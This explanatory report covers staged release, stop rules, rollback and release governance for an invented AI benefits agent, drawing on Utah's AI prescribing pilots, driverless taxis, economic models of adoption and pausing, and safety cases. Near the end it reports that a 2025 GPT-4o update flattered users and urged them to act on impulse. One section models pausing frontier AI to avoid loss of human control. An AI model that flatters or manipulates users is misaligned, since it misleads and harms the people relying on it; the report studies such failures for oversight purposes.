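A system can also pass the agreement target by luck. If its true rate of agreement is 93%, it has about a 29% chance of reaching 95% among 100 patients. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, only slightly above the target. Doctors can also agree with a wrong recommendation, particularly if they see it before they decide.

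Sampling makes rare errors harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were wrong. A 10% sample would contain one of them on average, but about 35% of the time it would contain none. In those months, the office would depend on patients to report a problem.

Utah's stop rule is stronger than its statistical evidence. The company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses direct prescribing, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. Because the rule sets these terms in advance, nobody has to negotiate them during an emergency.

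An older Utah pilot shows how hard it is to decide how many cases to require before the next phase. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, and its agreement originally allowed it to move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The state changed this to 250 in each group of medications. If there were five groups of equal size (an invented number), the next phase could have begun under the old rule after 50 prescriptions in each. Even with no errors in those 50, the upper bound on the error rate for any one group would have been about 6%.

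Doctronic also advanced slowly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months doctors still authorised every request, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, results from the first five months generally agreed with doctors, but the sample was small and the company's own doctors supplied the data.

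This caution didn't satisfy the state's medical board. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter of concern in April 2026, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that by July the board wanted the pilot halted. Releasing a system in stages limits how many people face a risk, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should have accepted that risk.

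### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis have the longest public record of staged release. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator let Cruise and its rival Waymo sell rides throughout the city at any hour despite objections from city officials. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's motor vehicle department asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise agreed but continued to expand in other cities.

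On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, and only an unusual test would have revealed the danger.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting its safety. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned in November. A year later the company admitted that it had given federal regulators a false crash report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

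Cruise and Waymo both passed a million driverless miles in early 2023, and by that October Cruise had driven about 5 million and Waymo about 7 million. These figures don't support the conclusion that Cruise went too fast while Waymo went slowly. The early safety evidence wasn't strong for either company. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles, so few that the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per million miles.

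Cruise differed more clearly in how it responded to warnings. Halving the fleet in one city reduced exposure there, but cars elsewhere ran on similar software. A stop rule should cover every place where the same fault could occur. The false report did more damage, because regulators can't supervise a staged release if they can't trust the evidence.

Waymo has since grown quickly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo typically enters a city in steps. A specialist first sits in the car, then employees ride without one, then Waymo invites people from a waiting list, and finally anyone can book. In Houston, more than 100,000 people from the list rode between February and August 2026, when the service opened to everyone. Waymo also put specialists back on board when it began driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai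 IONIQ 5, even though the software had covered many millions of miles in other cars. The benefits office should likewise return to an earlier stage when it changes something important.

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
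|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployment | About 80 | About 440 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from mandatory federal reports, regardless of who was at fault. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records for ordinary passenger vehicles on city streets, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since some streets are more dangerous. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo also raises the human figure for injuries, assuming that 32% go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are.

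Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in serious injuries. With three crashes on record, the expected number could plausibly be as high as nine, still about 85% below the human figure. But Waymo chose the method and publishes the results, and some of its choices could favour the company. It leaves out crashes where nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data would not count that car either. It also labels a case "unknown" in the serious category when it can't get the police report in time.

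Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Deaths are also too rare to give much evidence of how safe the cars are. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough if no one died, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In one crash in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

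The injury figures can also miss a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 vehicles because their software could drive them past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported about 20 such incidents, some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. The district said Waymo declined to keep its cars away from schools while children were boarding.

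Both recalls involved correlated failures. Waymo's overall record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than average drivers on those streets, but the company still needed to stop a particular behaviour when someone found it. Similarly, if a benefits agent had half the staff's error rate but misread every payslip from one employer, its operator would need to stop that behaviour.

### What to watch after release

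The office should monitor signals that arrive before a household misses its rent. These include the number of stops the agent proposes each day, how often caseworkers refuse them, which income limit the agent applies, and how many households phone about a letter. It should also break the figures down by employer, language and type of income.

Weekly totals can reveal a fault too small to exceed the daily cap. At full release, 15 extra stops a day would raise the total for a five-day week from about 150 to 225, far more than ordinary variation would explain.

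IMDA recommends halting the agent after a serious alert until a person has looked at it, while minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review. It also advises keeping logs that nobody can delete, because investigators may otherwise have no record of a failure.

The supplier may also update the model. *Statement 35* tells agencies to understand automatic updates and how to switch them off. If the supplier allows it, the benefits office should stay on a fixed version, run its test cases on any new version, then try it on a small share of cases before using it for the rest. IMDA suggests a light review for a small change in wording and a full review for a new model or more autonomy, but the office should rerun its tests either way.

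### Stop rules and rollback

A stop rule should name a measurable condition, the action that follows and the person who may restart the system. The Australian standard's *Statement 36* recommends returning automatically to the last stable version after a critical failure the agency has defined in advance, and having a person decide what to do after other failures. The office might use these rules at the 10% stage:

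| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| A payment stops without a caseworker's approval in the log | The payment system immediately refuses all instructions from the agent |
| The agent applies an outdated income limit | The same |
| The agent proposes six wrong stops in a month | The supervisor suspends it that day |
| Stops double for one employer or language group | Caseworkers take over that group while the office investigates |

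The agent's developer shouldn't be able to restart it alone, and neither should a manager whose target depends on how many cases it handles.

Rolling back may be impossible if the developer has retired the old model, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last stable version may also contain last month's income limit, so an office that restored it in a hurry could cause the old-rule fault while trying to fix something else. The office should therefore store the benefit rules separately from the agent and check the current limit after every rollback.

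An office can only know whether a rollback works by trying it. In a drill, the supervisor suspends the agent without warning on an ordinary morning. The office then measures how long the last instruction takes to stop, and checks whether any half-finished cases are missing and whether caseworkers can find the files.

People are the final fallback, but relying on them gets harder as the release grows. If the office suspends the agent at the 10% stage, staff who decide 9,000 cases a month have to take on 1,000 more. After full release, a smaller staff may have to take back all 10,000. IMDA also warns that staff may forget how to do a critical task by hand. To keep their skills in use, the office could permanently reserve a random 5% of cases, or 500 a month, for caseworkers to decide without the agent. Those decisions would also provide a continuing comparison with the agent's. The caseworkers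 needed for 500 cases couldn't handle all 10,000, so the office would also need a list of trained people it could recall and a rule that payments continue while cases wait.

A human fallback can fail when many requests arrive together. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a junction with no working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. The requests piled up, some cars waited in the road, and Waymo suspended its service. The benefits office should plan its fallback for a day when every case needs a person.

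### The duty to suspend under Article 26

Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems. A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must notify the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

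The deployer doesn't have to wait for proof of harm before suspending the system. But Article 26 doesn't specify an error rate that triggers the duty, so the office's own stop rules would have to set one. The duty takes effect on December 2, 2027, the same postponed date as the Article 27 assessment, with the same rules for older systems.

Reports are useful only if they come from people who see the failures. The office should print a phone number on every letter to households, let caseworkers report errors without being blamed, and record wrong proposals that a caseworker caught in time. A rise in those near misses can warn the office before any payment stops.

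### When rollback cannot undo the harm

Restoring the software doesn't undo its effects outside the system. The office can restart a payment and refund a bank charge, but it can't take back a letter that gave a household's new address to an abusive former partner. It may not recover money sent to a thief. If a landlord has already evicted a family and let the flat to someone else, paying the missed money won't get the home back.

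For these harms, a smaller stage reduces the number of victims but doesn't make the harm easier to repair. Even a perfect stop rule takes effect only after the first warning sign, which may be an eviction. The office should prevent such harms from the start, for example by having a person check the address before any letter goes to a household whose address is protected. Where it can't prevent the harm, it can delay the action until someone has had time to object, or leave the action to staff at every stage.

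## Deciding whether to release now or test longer

Longer tests and smaller stages reduce the harm a faulty agent can do, but they also delay any good it would do. The benefits office expects the agent to wrongly stop 30 fewer payments a month than staff do. If the agent is sound, each month of delay therefore means about 30 more households wrongly lose a payment. But in any month of early use, the agent could apply an outdated income limit and stop 800 payments at once (the old-rule fault). The harm from waiting is easier to overlook because it comes from the usual staff errors, and nobody blames the delay.

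### Comparing the options over two months

The office can release the agent for all cases now, test it for two months first, or start with 10% of cases. It can compare these options by counting how many wrong stops each one avoids relative to leaving every decision to staff, then subtracting any that the option adds. All the figures are invented.

The two months include one rule change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has the old-rule fault. A sound agent avoids 2 × 30 = 60 wrong stops, and a faulty one brings no benefit. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the daily caps and caseworker approvals for now, so the fault does its full damage.

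With full release, there is a 90% chance of avoiding 60 wrong stops and a 10% chance of adding 800:

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 800 = 54 − 80 = −26.

During a two-month test, staff make every decision, so the agent avoids nothing. If the test catches the fault 80% of the time, there is still a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance that the office releases a faulty agent afterwards:

0 − 0.02 × 800 = −16.

At a 10% stage, a sound agent avoids 6 wrong stops and a faulty one adds 80. Those 80 may not be enough to reveal the fault, because the office could mistake them for a bad month of ordinary errors. If live use reveals the fault 80% of the time, there is again a 2% chance that the office extends a faulty agent to all cases:

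0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 80 − 0.02 × 800 = 5.4 − 8 − 16 = −18.6.

If live use reveals the fault 95% of the time, that chance falls to 0.5%:

5.4 − 8 − 0.005 × 800 = 5.4 − 8 − 4 = −6.6.

The ranking depends on how likely the fault is.

| Chance of the fault | Full release | Two-month test | 10% stage, 80% detection | 10% stage, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | −8 | −6.3 | −0.3 |
| 10% | −26 | −16 | −18.6 | −6.6 |
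| 20% | −112 | −32 | −43.2 | −19.2 |

If q is the chance of the fault, full release scores 60(1 − q) − 800q, or 60 − 860q, and testing scores −160q. The two are equal when 700q = 60, so testing scores higher once q exceeds about 8.6%.

Let d be the chance that live use reveals the fault. When q is 10%, the stage scores −2.6 − 80(1 − d), which is better than the test's −16 if d is above about 83%. The office can raise d, for example by logging which income limit the agent applies to each case.

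At a 10% chance of the fault, every option scores worse than keeping the office's staff and never using the agent, which would score zero. But these scores leave out the agent's benefits after the first two months. From then on, a sound or repaired agent avoids 30 wrong stops a month under every option, so even full release would make up its average loss of 26 within a month.

The office can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop testing. If a two-month test finds no fault, the chance that the fault exists falls from 10% to about 2%, which leaves an expected harm of about 17 wrong stops. Even a perfect further test couldn't prevent more than that, and each extra month of testing leads to about 30 wrong stops. On these figures, the office shouldn't test for much more than another two weeks.

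### How the assumptions change the answer

Counting wrong stops means treating every household's loss as equal. In the earlier estimate, a household with an ordinary error waited a week for its money, but the 800 households hit by the old-rule fault waited a total of 8,400 weeks because their appeals piled up. If the office counts weeks without money instead, full release scores 54 − 840 = −786 and the test scores −168. By this measure, testing beats full release once the chance of the fault exceeds about 0.9%, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure.

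Limits on the agent strengthen the case for releasing now. With the cap of 50 stops a day and a supervisor who investigates as soon as the agent reaches it, the fault wrongly stops 50 payments instead of 800. Full release then scores 54 − 5 = 49, and the test scores −1. A working cap can therefore help households more than two months of testing, and it lets the agent start helping them sooner.

That result doesn't justify skipping tests. It assumes that the cap works and that the agent really makes 20 errors a month. If the agent made as many ordinary errors as the staff, it would have no benefit to set against the fault. The office's first tests can check a few thousand old cases in days, and the results could change its decision completely. The office also needs a separate acceptance threshold for a single bad month. When the fault has a 5% chance of occurring and there is no cap, full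 release has the highest score in the table, but it also has a 5% chance of stopping payments to 800 households.

### Self-driving cars and the cost of waiting for perfection

The best-known attempt to estimate the harm caused by delaying a release is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report on self-driving cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND. They asked whether the United States should let people buy them once they were 10% safer than the average human driver or wait until they were 75% or 90% safer.

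Kalra and Groves (2017) describe their model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. It varies how widely automated cars spread, how they affect demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The researchers ran 500 scenarios, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them.

| | Release when slightly safer | Release when nearly perfect |
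|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Almost perfect |
| When the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | At release |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the report as finding that early release saved more lives in every scenario in the long term and in nearly every scenario in the short term.

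The initial 10% safety advantage explains little of the 520,000-life gap between the two scenarios. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, making every car 10% safer for 20 years would save about 74,000 lives. Most of the gap arises later, because the cars improve by driving on public roads and, with people buying them 20 years earlier, many more are in use once they are nearly perfect.

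The result therefore depends on the cars learning from use. A benefits agent learns from use only if somebody finds its errors, traces their causes and corrects the system, and a supplier may do none of this. Without that work, the only argument for early release is that the agent avoids 30 wrong stops a month from the start.

Kalra also didn't recommend releasing the cars as early as possible. A crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry, so Kalra thought the safety level required for release should probably be somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The researchers acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said he had no influence on the report.

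### What the critics of early release object to

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, question whether a small safety advantage can justify release when nobody can measure it. American drivers cause about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 20 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing it with 95% confidence. Waymo has driven about 271 million miles. A rule that allows release when a fleet is 10% safer than human drivers therefore relies on a forecast, as the benefits office does with its expected 0.2%.

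They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose a self-driving car is 10% safer than the average car only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The software might drive worse than a person would in the same car, but the comparison wouldn't show this. Similarly, the benefits office might introduce a clearer reporting form together with its agent and credit the agent with all the improvement. If the form alone would cut the staff's wrong stops from 50 to 30 a month, the office should give it to the staff now. Waiting for the agent would then result in 10 avoidable wrong stops a month instead of 30, and testing would be better than full release once the chance of the fault exceeded about 3%.

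Even if early release lowers total deaths, it may expose today's road users to extra danger so that future ones benefit from what the cars learn. Koopman and Widen call this ethically controversial. The RAND comparison adds up lives over 50 years, so it doesn't show whether that exchange is fair. Koopman and Widen also warn of correlated failures, such as a faulty update that causes a cluster of severe crashes before anyone can reverse it.

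In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children hit on marked crossings by cars running red lights. Few people would call that a success. Koopman therefore wants a system to meet several limits at once, including causing no more overall harm than human drivers and not substantially increasing risk for any identifiable group. Once a system meets a limit, the prospect of further improvement on that measure is no reason to delay release.

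The disagreement with Kalra and Groves is therefore smaller than the titles suggest, since neither side asks for perfection. They differ on what requirements a system must meet before release besides a better average. The benefits office's separate thresholds for the group with the highest error rate and for a single bad month are examples of such requirements.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described another difficulty with waiting for better evidence. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't know what harm it will do until they have used it widely, and by then they depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive.

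Before release, the benefits office can cancel its agent by writing to the supplier, but it has only test results to judge the agent by. Two years after release, it will know how the agent has handled thousands of households' cases. Cancelling may be harder by then, because the caseworkers may have left, the arrears system may rely on the agent's records, and the city may have spent the savings.

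The precautionary principle addresses the dilemma by calling for action while change is still easy. Collingridge preferred to make mistakes easier to correct, through small steps, flexible technology and quick learning. For the office, this means keeping some caseworkers' skills current, storing its records in a format that other systems can read, and signing a short contract. These measures have a cost, but they let the office act on what it learns after release.

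### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have modeled how fast to adopt a technology that might be harmful. Their advice differs mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. A disaster may occur, after which the technology does more harm than good, and some sectors that have adopted it can't go back. The paper gives the example of schools, which may be unable to remove AI chatbots even if these turn out to damage learning.

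Let μ (mu) be the current belief that a disaster will happen. If it is going to happen, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year. As long as nothing goes wrong, the belief falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

For example, suppose μ starts at 10% and half of all such disasters would show themselves within a year. After one quiet year μ is about 5%, and after two it is just under 3%. A sector should adopt the technology when

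gain now > μ × λ × η × loss if trapped,

where η (eta) is the chance that the sector can't go back. As μ falls, more sectors pass this test, so adoption should be gradual. It typically starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the harm grows with the technology's power, faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the future more valuable relative to the present, so little is lost by a short delay in comparison. They also find that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. A government that can't set a separate tax for each sector can still help by keeping the technology out of the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk is low enough.

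In this model, people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which only use reveals the harm. His model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period, but a harmful technology also does damage d, which is larger than b. Wider use in the first period makes it more likely that any harm is discovered before the second.

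If people can undo their adoption, full use in the first period is worthwhile when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0,

where δ (delta) is the weight on the second period. The last term is the value of learning, because people continue only if the technology proves harmless. Take b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9. Without learning, adoption pays only if μ is below 20%. With learning, it pays up to about 32%, so it can be right to accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is harmful.

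If adoption is irreversible, people can learn of the harm but can't escape it. With the same numbers, full use from the start is best only if μ is below about 12%. At 20%, it is best to begin at half scale. In a commentary for general readers, Gans (2024) therefore recommends finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible.

A deployer can use different models for different faults in the same system, because faults come to light in different ways. The benefits office will learn about the old-rule fault mainly over time, as the council changes the rules, but it can find out whether caseworkers trust the agent too much only when they use it.

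### Why a speed limit can work better than a pause

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator. It also cares too little about the harm to others, or gains too much if the technology succeeds. The regulator can use taxes, fixed caps or other rules, but doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants.

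Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps the scale of the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The firm may scale up as fast as it likes below the cap. The regulator sets each cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

The proof has two main steps. First, the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can do better than the regulator's own preferred path, so no rule can guarantee a better result. Second, the firm's private knowledge never makes the result worse under the cap. The firm can't exceed the cap, so it can only use what it knows to go more slowly. Because it undercounts harm, any news bad enough to slow it down is also bad enough to justify the delay for everyone else.

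They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only one of the rules with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because firms may ignore a threat they don't expect the regulator to carry out.

The benefits office could apply the idea to its own managers. If a manager has a target for the number of cases the agent handles, the office can cap the agent's share at each stage and leave the manager free to go more slowly. A manager who holds back despite the target may have noticed a problem that isn't in the figures yet. The theorem applies less directly here because the office can reduce the agent's share again, at least while it still has enough caseworkers. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap, who should decide and how to enforce it.

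### When pausing first is not best

Deciding to pause also means choosing when to pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) studies this choice for a company developing the most advanced AI, where the feared outcome is a permanent loss of human control. During a pause, the company uses the freed computing power for safety research.

Let m be the safety knowledge gained in a month, measured by the share of later risk it removes. Let A be the total risk still ahead and w the monthly risk from the model the company already has. A short pause reduces the overall risk if

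mA > w.

Early on, A is large and w is small, so pausing first looks best. But later models may make safety research more productive, and some of what researchers learn from an early model may not apply to its successors. Gan tests both effects on an 18-month development period with a 12-month pause. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe in this scenario is 75%.

| Safety research on the final model | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk if the pause comes first | Fall in risk at the best time |
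|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting to pause makes a noticeable difference only when both effects are present, and even then it adds just three points. Pausing too late is a bigger danger, because by then the existing model is risky and there is little future risk left to prevent. Slowing development can also increase the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, one set of limits that stretched development from 18 to 30 months would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the company would spend longer with dangerous models.

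These numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats them as judgements, not estimates, and notes that other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower. The comparison is more useful for its reasoning that a pause should come when people can learn the most from it, but before the danger arrives.

For the old-rule fault, that moment is the rule change. Suppose the office releases the agent for all cases but suspends it for one week when the rules change. Staff decide that week's cases while the agent works in shadow, so the office can see whether it has the new limit. The pause costs about 7 of the 60 avoided wrong stops. If it catches the fault 80% of the time, the score is

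0.9 × 53 − 0.02 × 800 = 47.7 − 16 = about 32,

compared with −16 for the two-month test. This works only because the office knows the fault exists and when it would appear. It still needs a test and a staged release to look for faults that nobody has predicted.

### When competitors are in a race

A company may skip safety work because it fears that a rival will finish first. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to develop a powerful AI system. Companies that skip safety precautions work s times as fast as those that take them, but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. The first company to finish wins a large prize, and companies that finish together share it.

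When the prize is close, the cost of precautions hardly matters. If everyone is careful, two companies each get half the prize. If both rush, they share prizes s times as often but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the companies as a group when 1 > s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Companies don't necessarily choose what is best for the group. Suppose rushing makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% risk of a setback. The table shows a company's average winnings, as a share of the prize, over the time a careful company needs to finish.

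| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A company earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does. But if both rush, each gets 0.3, while each would get 0.5 if both were careful. This is known in game theory as the prisoner's dilemma.

Han and colleagues assume that companies tend to imitate whichever strategy is earning more. Under that process, careful behaviour spreads only when

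p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When s is 1.5, being careful is better for the companies as a group once the risk of a setback exceeds about 33%, but they still rush until it exceeds about 78%. Regulation helps when the risk is between those two figures. Companies are careful anyway above 78%, and forcing them to be careful below 33% makes them worse off on average. Careful strategies do better when the prize is far away, because steady earnings then matter more than finishing first.

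The model measures welfare by what the companies gain, but when a supplier rushes a benefits agent to market, households bear much of the harm. Counting their losses would make safety the better choice for society at a setback risk below 33%, but it wouldn't change what the supplier earns. The range in which companies rush against the public interest would therefore be wider than 33% to 78%.

A buyer can change some of these incentives. The city rewards speed if it gives its contract to the first supplier with a working agent, but when it sets a date and compares the test results of every supplier ready by then, finishing a month early brings no advantage.

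### Whether speed and safety always conflict

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that speed and safety can go together, although all these models treat them as opposites. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams every year to measure how often they release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes cause failures, and how quickly the team recovers.

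In DORA's 2024 survey, the best-performing teams could release whenever they needed to and reported that about 5% of their changes failed. The slowest group released at most once a month and reported about 40%. Frequent releases probably fail less often because they are small, so teams can test them automatically, find the cause of a problem quickly and undo the change. A team that saves up six months of changes has to check them all together.

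The pattern has an exception in the same survey, where the second-fastest group reported a failure rate of about 20%, twice that of the next-fastest group. The teams also reported these figures themselves, and good management could make a team both fast and reliable without either causing the other.

Writing code faster with AI doesn't help users if testing and review can't keep up. In the 2024 survey, teams that used more AI tended to deliver software slightly more slowly and less reliably. In the 2025 survey, they tended to deliver faster, but their delivery was still less stable.

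For the benefits office, this is a reason to correct errors quickly but expand the agent's role slowly. At the 10% stage, correcting a wrong income limit within a day instead of two weeks would cut the number of cases decided with it from about 500 to about 50. To work that quickly, the office needs automatic tests and a practised rollback, which also make the agent safer. But restoring the software can't give a household its home back, so the office still needs evidence before it gives the agent more cases.

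## Making the priority hold under pressure

All of these rules assume that people will keep to them when it is inconvenient. Suppose the city has announced a launch date for the benefits agent and has already put the savings into next year's budget. The office tests the agent on 3,390 cases with a limit of ten wrong stops, and the agent makes 14. A manager points out that staff would have made about 17, so the agent still did better. (The details of the office are invented, as before.)

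Accepting the manager's argument would weaken the test. An agent no better than the staff has about a 5% chance of passing with a limit of 10, about 28% with a limit of 14, and about 47% if the office accepts any number below 17. The office can test the agent again, but only against a new limit strict enough to account for the second attempt.

### Who can stop a release

One named person should decide whether the agent goes live and answer for the result. In the benefits office this could be the director of housing support, who also has to face the households whose payments stop. A committee can advise the director, but if its members decide jointly, each can assume somebody else has checked for the old-rule fault.

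Someone who doesn't answer to the project team should review the evidence. The city's auditor could do this, with full access to the logs and a budget that the project manager can't cut. It is less clear whether the reviewer should have a veto. A reviewer who gets blamed for every accident but gets no credit for a good launch may block releases too often, while one who can only advise is easy to ignore. The office could stop a release automatically if the system misses a threshold, and require the director to answer the reviewer's other objections in writing.

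Sometimes the office will have a good reason to break its own rules. If the supervisor falls ill on the day of the rollback drill, the director might allow the next stage to begin without the drill. The office should record who approved the exception, why, what protects households in the meantime, and the date the exception ends.

Caseworkers and engineers often notice a problem first. They need a way to reach the reviewer without going through their manager, a written answer by a set deadline, and protection from punishment. The answer matters as much as the protection, since the lawyer who warned the Dutch tax administration in 2017 put the warning in writing and that wasn't enough. Legal protection is patchy. California's 2025 law SB 53 protects certain staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it wouldn't help a caseworker who reports that an agent is stopping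 the wrong payments.

Each arrangement can exist on paper and still fail.

| Arrangement | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The owner's own performance target is the launch date | The owner can't explain the largest remaining risk |
| Independent reviewer | The project team sends the evidence the day before launch | The reviewer never refuses a release or asks for changes |
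| Threshold set in advance | Managers move it once they know the score | The final version of the threshold is newer than the results |
| Safety case | The team writes it to defend a decision it has already made | It contains no evidence against release |
| Recorded exceptions | The director keeps renewing a temporary exception | The same rule has had an exception at every stage |
| Protection for objectors | People who object stop getting good assignments | The press hears about problems before the director does |

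Some of these signs are ambiguous. A reviewer who has approved 12 releases in a row may have seen 12 good ones. But if one release in five deserved a refusal, a competent reviewer would approve 12 in a row only about 7% of the time, so the city should at least look at how the reviewer reached those decisions.

### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Whoever writes a safety case has to state which claim each test result supports, so reviewers don't have to work out for themselves what the results show and can see where the argument is weak.

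Suppose the office wants to raise the agent's share from 1,000 cases a month to 3,000. Its main claim is that households will be no more likely to wrongly lose a payment than they are now, and that no single fault will stop many payments. The case might rest on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What could be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes fewer wrong stops than staff | Eight wrong proposals in 3,390 live cases | The rate may be higher for irregular wages |
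| Caseworkers catch wrong proposals | They caught 16 of 20 planted errors | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| New income limits reach the agent on time | One rule change without a fault | One success is very little evidence |
| The daily cap contains a fault | The payment system refused every stop above the cap in a test | The cap may not cover reductions |

The third claim is too weak to support the main one, so the argument about large faults depends almost entirely on the cap. The reviewer therefore knows to spend more time testing the cap, and the director knows that nobody should raise it casually.

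A safety case can also give false comfort. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, but in his official review in 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". People had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. The benefits office could guard against this by asking the reviewer to write the best argument against release and having the director answer it before signing.

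### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its own account of why it released the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

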